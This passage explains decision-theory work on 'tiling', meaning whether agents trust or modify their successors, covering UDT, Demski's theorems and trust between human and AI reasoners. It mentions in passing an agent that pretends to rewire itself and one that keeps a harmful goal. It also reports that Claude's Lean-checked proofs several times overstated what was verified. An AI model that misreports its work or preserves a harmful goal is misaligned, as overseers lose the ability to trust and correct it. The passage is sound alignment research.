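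Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. UDT recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the standard example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying. Before the flip, however, a commitment to pay was worth $45 on average, so a UDT agent pays. Agents that follow other theories may want to bind their later selves, which gives them a reason to modify themselves.

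An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each situation separately, while an agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible situation, in one calculation. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, without remembering the first press, and receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. With UDT 1.1 it chooses green both times, but with UDT 1.0 it chooses red if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice will be red.

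The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only fairness, meaning that the value of a policy depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good substitute without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and later behave as the rewired robot would have. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance, so no part of the agent has to trust a decision that another part has yet to make.

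UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the buttons example. The second theorem therefore adds the assumption that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good as the agent's own. Together with fairness, this coordination assumption implies that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, because the substitute policy without self-modification is just as good overall.

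Demski and colleagues admit that this result nearly assumes what it was meant to explain. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of how it makes decisions.

### Faith in joint argmax

Their third theorem tries to derive self-trust from the agent's knowledge of its own decision rule. It allows only modifications that fix a single later response and do not trigger further modifications. Suppose the agent is considering a modification that would force its later self to choose X:

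1. By a fairness assumption, forcing X is worth the same as not modifying anything and choosing X later anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action now, without self-modification, and a response later.
3. By an assumption called "faith in joint argmax", the agent expects at least the value of the best combination if its later self plays its part in it, whatever that part turns out to be.
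4. By a coordination assumption, the later self's part in the best combination is the same as the response that looks best when considered separately.
5. The agent knows that its later self will choose the response that looks best, although it does not know which response this is. So it expects to do at least as well without the modification.

"Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The assumption in step 3 is demanding even when there is only one later choice, between A and B. Suppose the agent expects 6 if its later self chooses A and 9 if it chooses B, but has not yet compared these estimates. It might reasonably expect about 7.5 from "whichever option has the higher estimate", but the assumption requires it to expect at least 9.

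Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent does not have to predict its later actions, but it has to estimate their value as accurately as if it could.

The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors would allow this without contradiction, but nobody can compute the probabilities it describes. Logical induction is computable, but its early probabilities can be almost anything. This is a serious problem for UDT because it relies on the agent's initial beliefs.

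All three theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. If modifying itself and staying the same look equally good to the agent, the theorems do not determine which it will do.

### Weakening the assumptions

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to the third theorem, replaces the demanding assumption with one about learning. It first shows that if the agent's estimate of its later choice falls short by some amount, a self-modification can look better than leaving itself alone by at most that amount. It then shows that, under further conditions, the average shortfall tends to zero for an agent that makes similar decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards.

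One of those conditions is that the agent's choice in one situation provides no evidence about its choice in another. Without this condition, an agent can misjudge its options even if it knows the value of every combination:

| | Other choice is good | Other choice is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Action B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But suppose the agent believes that its other choice will be bad if it chooses A and good if it chooses B. It then expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B.

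The follow-up describes two ways to drop the independence condition. The first requires the agent's actual choice in one situation to be the best one regardless of what it does in the other. This may limit the agent to suboptimal policies. The second requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often, so it applies only to agents that make repeated decisions.

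A guarantee that the average tends to zero also allows the agent to prefer self-modification on rare occasions, such as rounds 10, 100 and 1,000, and one irreversible modification may be enough to cause harm. The follow-up still assumes that each modification changes a single response. It leaves open what happens if a successor learns its own probabilities separately from its parent, as is usual when one agent builds another.

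Demski relaxed a different assumption in a 2025 paper, *Communication & Trust*. The earlier theorems treat self-modifications as a special class of actions that always work. In the new paper, any action has some chance of disrupting the agent's later calculations. Demski's January 2026 *Understanding Trust Project Update* calls this an incremental improvement.

### From self-trust to justified trust

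Demski no longer pursues the approach based on Löb's theorem, and wrote in the comments on *Seeking Collaborators* that probabilistic results seem strong enough. According to the mentor profile *Abram Demski*, he has also moved from perfecting decision theory to a model closer to what happens at leading AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress. The question is when the first should trust the second.

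Demski's *What Comes With Cheap Math* describes early work on this question with Anson Berns in 2026. They took a criterion for trustworthiness from a philosophy paper, *Deference Done Better*, adapted it to logical inductors, and investigated which proposals satisfy it. The language model Claude wrote most of the proofs and checked them with Lean, which several times exposed large gaps between a claimed result and what Lean had verified.

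Lean can't check whether a theorem models reality well, and Demski lists several ways this one doesn't. It uses a simple decision theory that leaves out updatelessness, and it ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, where a prediction influences what it predicts. It also addresses only whether people give an AI the right objective, not whether the AI ends up pursuing it.

Avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough, and the clearest example is trust between a person and an AI. The tiling theorems compare options by the agent's own beliefs and goals. An agent with a harmful goal can satisfy every assumption, and the theorems then imply that it does not strictly prefer to change that goal.

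An agent can also be wrong to trust its own beliefs. Suppose a logical inductor learns from the theorems of U, which wrongly proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed. The inductor's probability that a light wired to this search will eventually come on approaches 1. The self-trust theorem still applies, so the inductor expects its later probabilities to be reliable. It also learns not to expect the light within any particular computable time, so further waiting does not change its belief that the light will eventually come on.

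"Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that use probabilities" is a reasonable summary of Armstrong's observation, but a poor argument for trusting such agents. Löb's theorem rules out one way for agents that rely on proofs to establish trust. When the theorem does not apply, trust may be possible, but whether it is justified still depends on the successor's goals and the accuracy of its beliefs.
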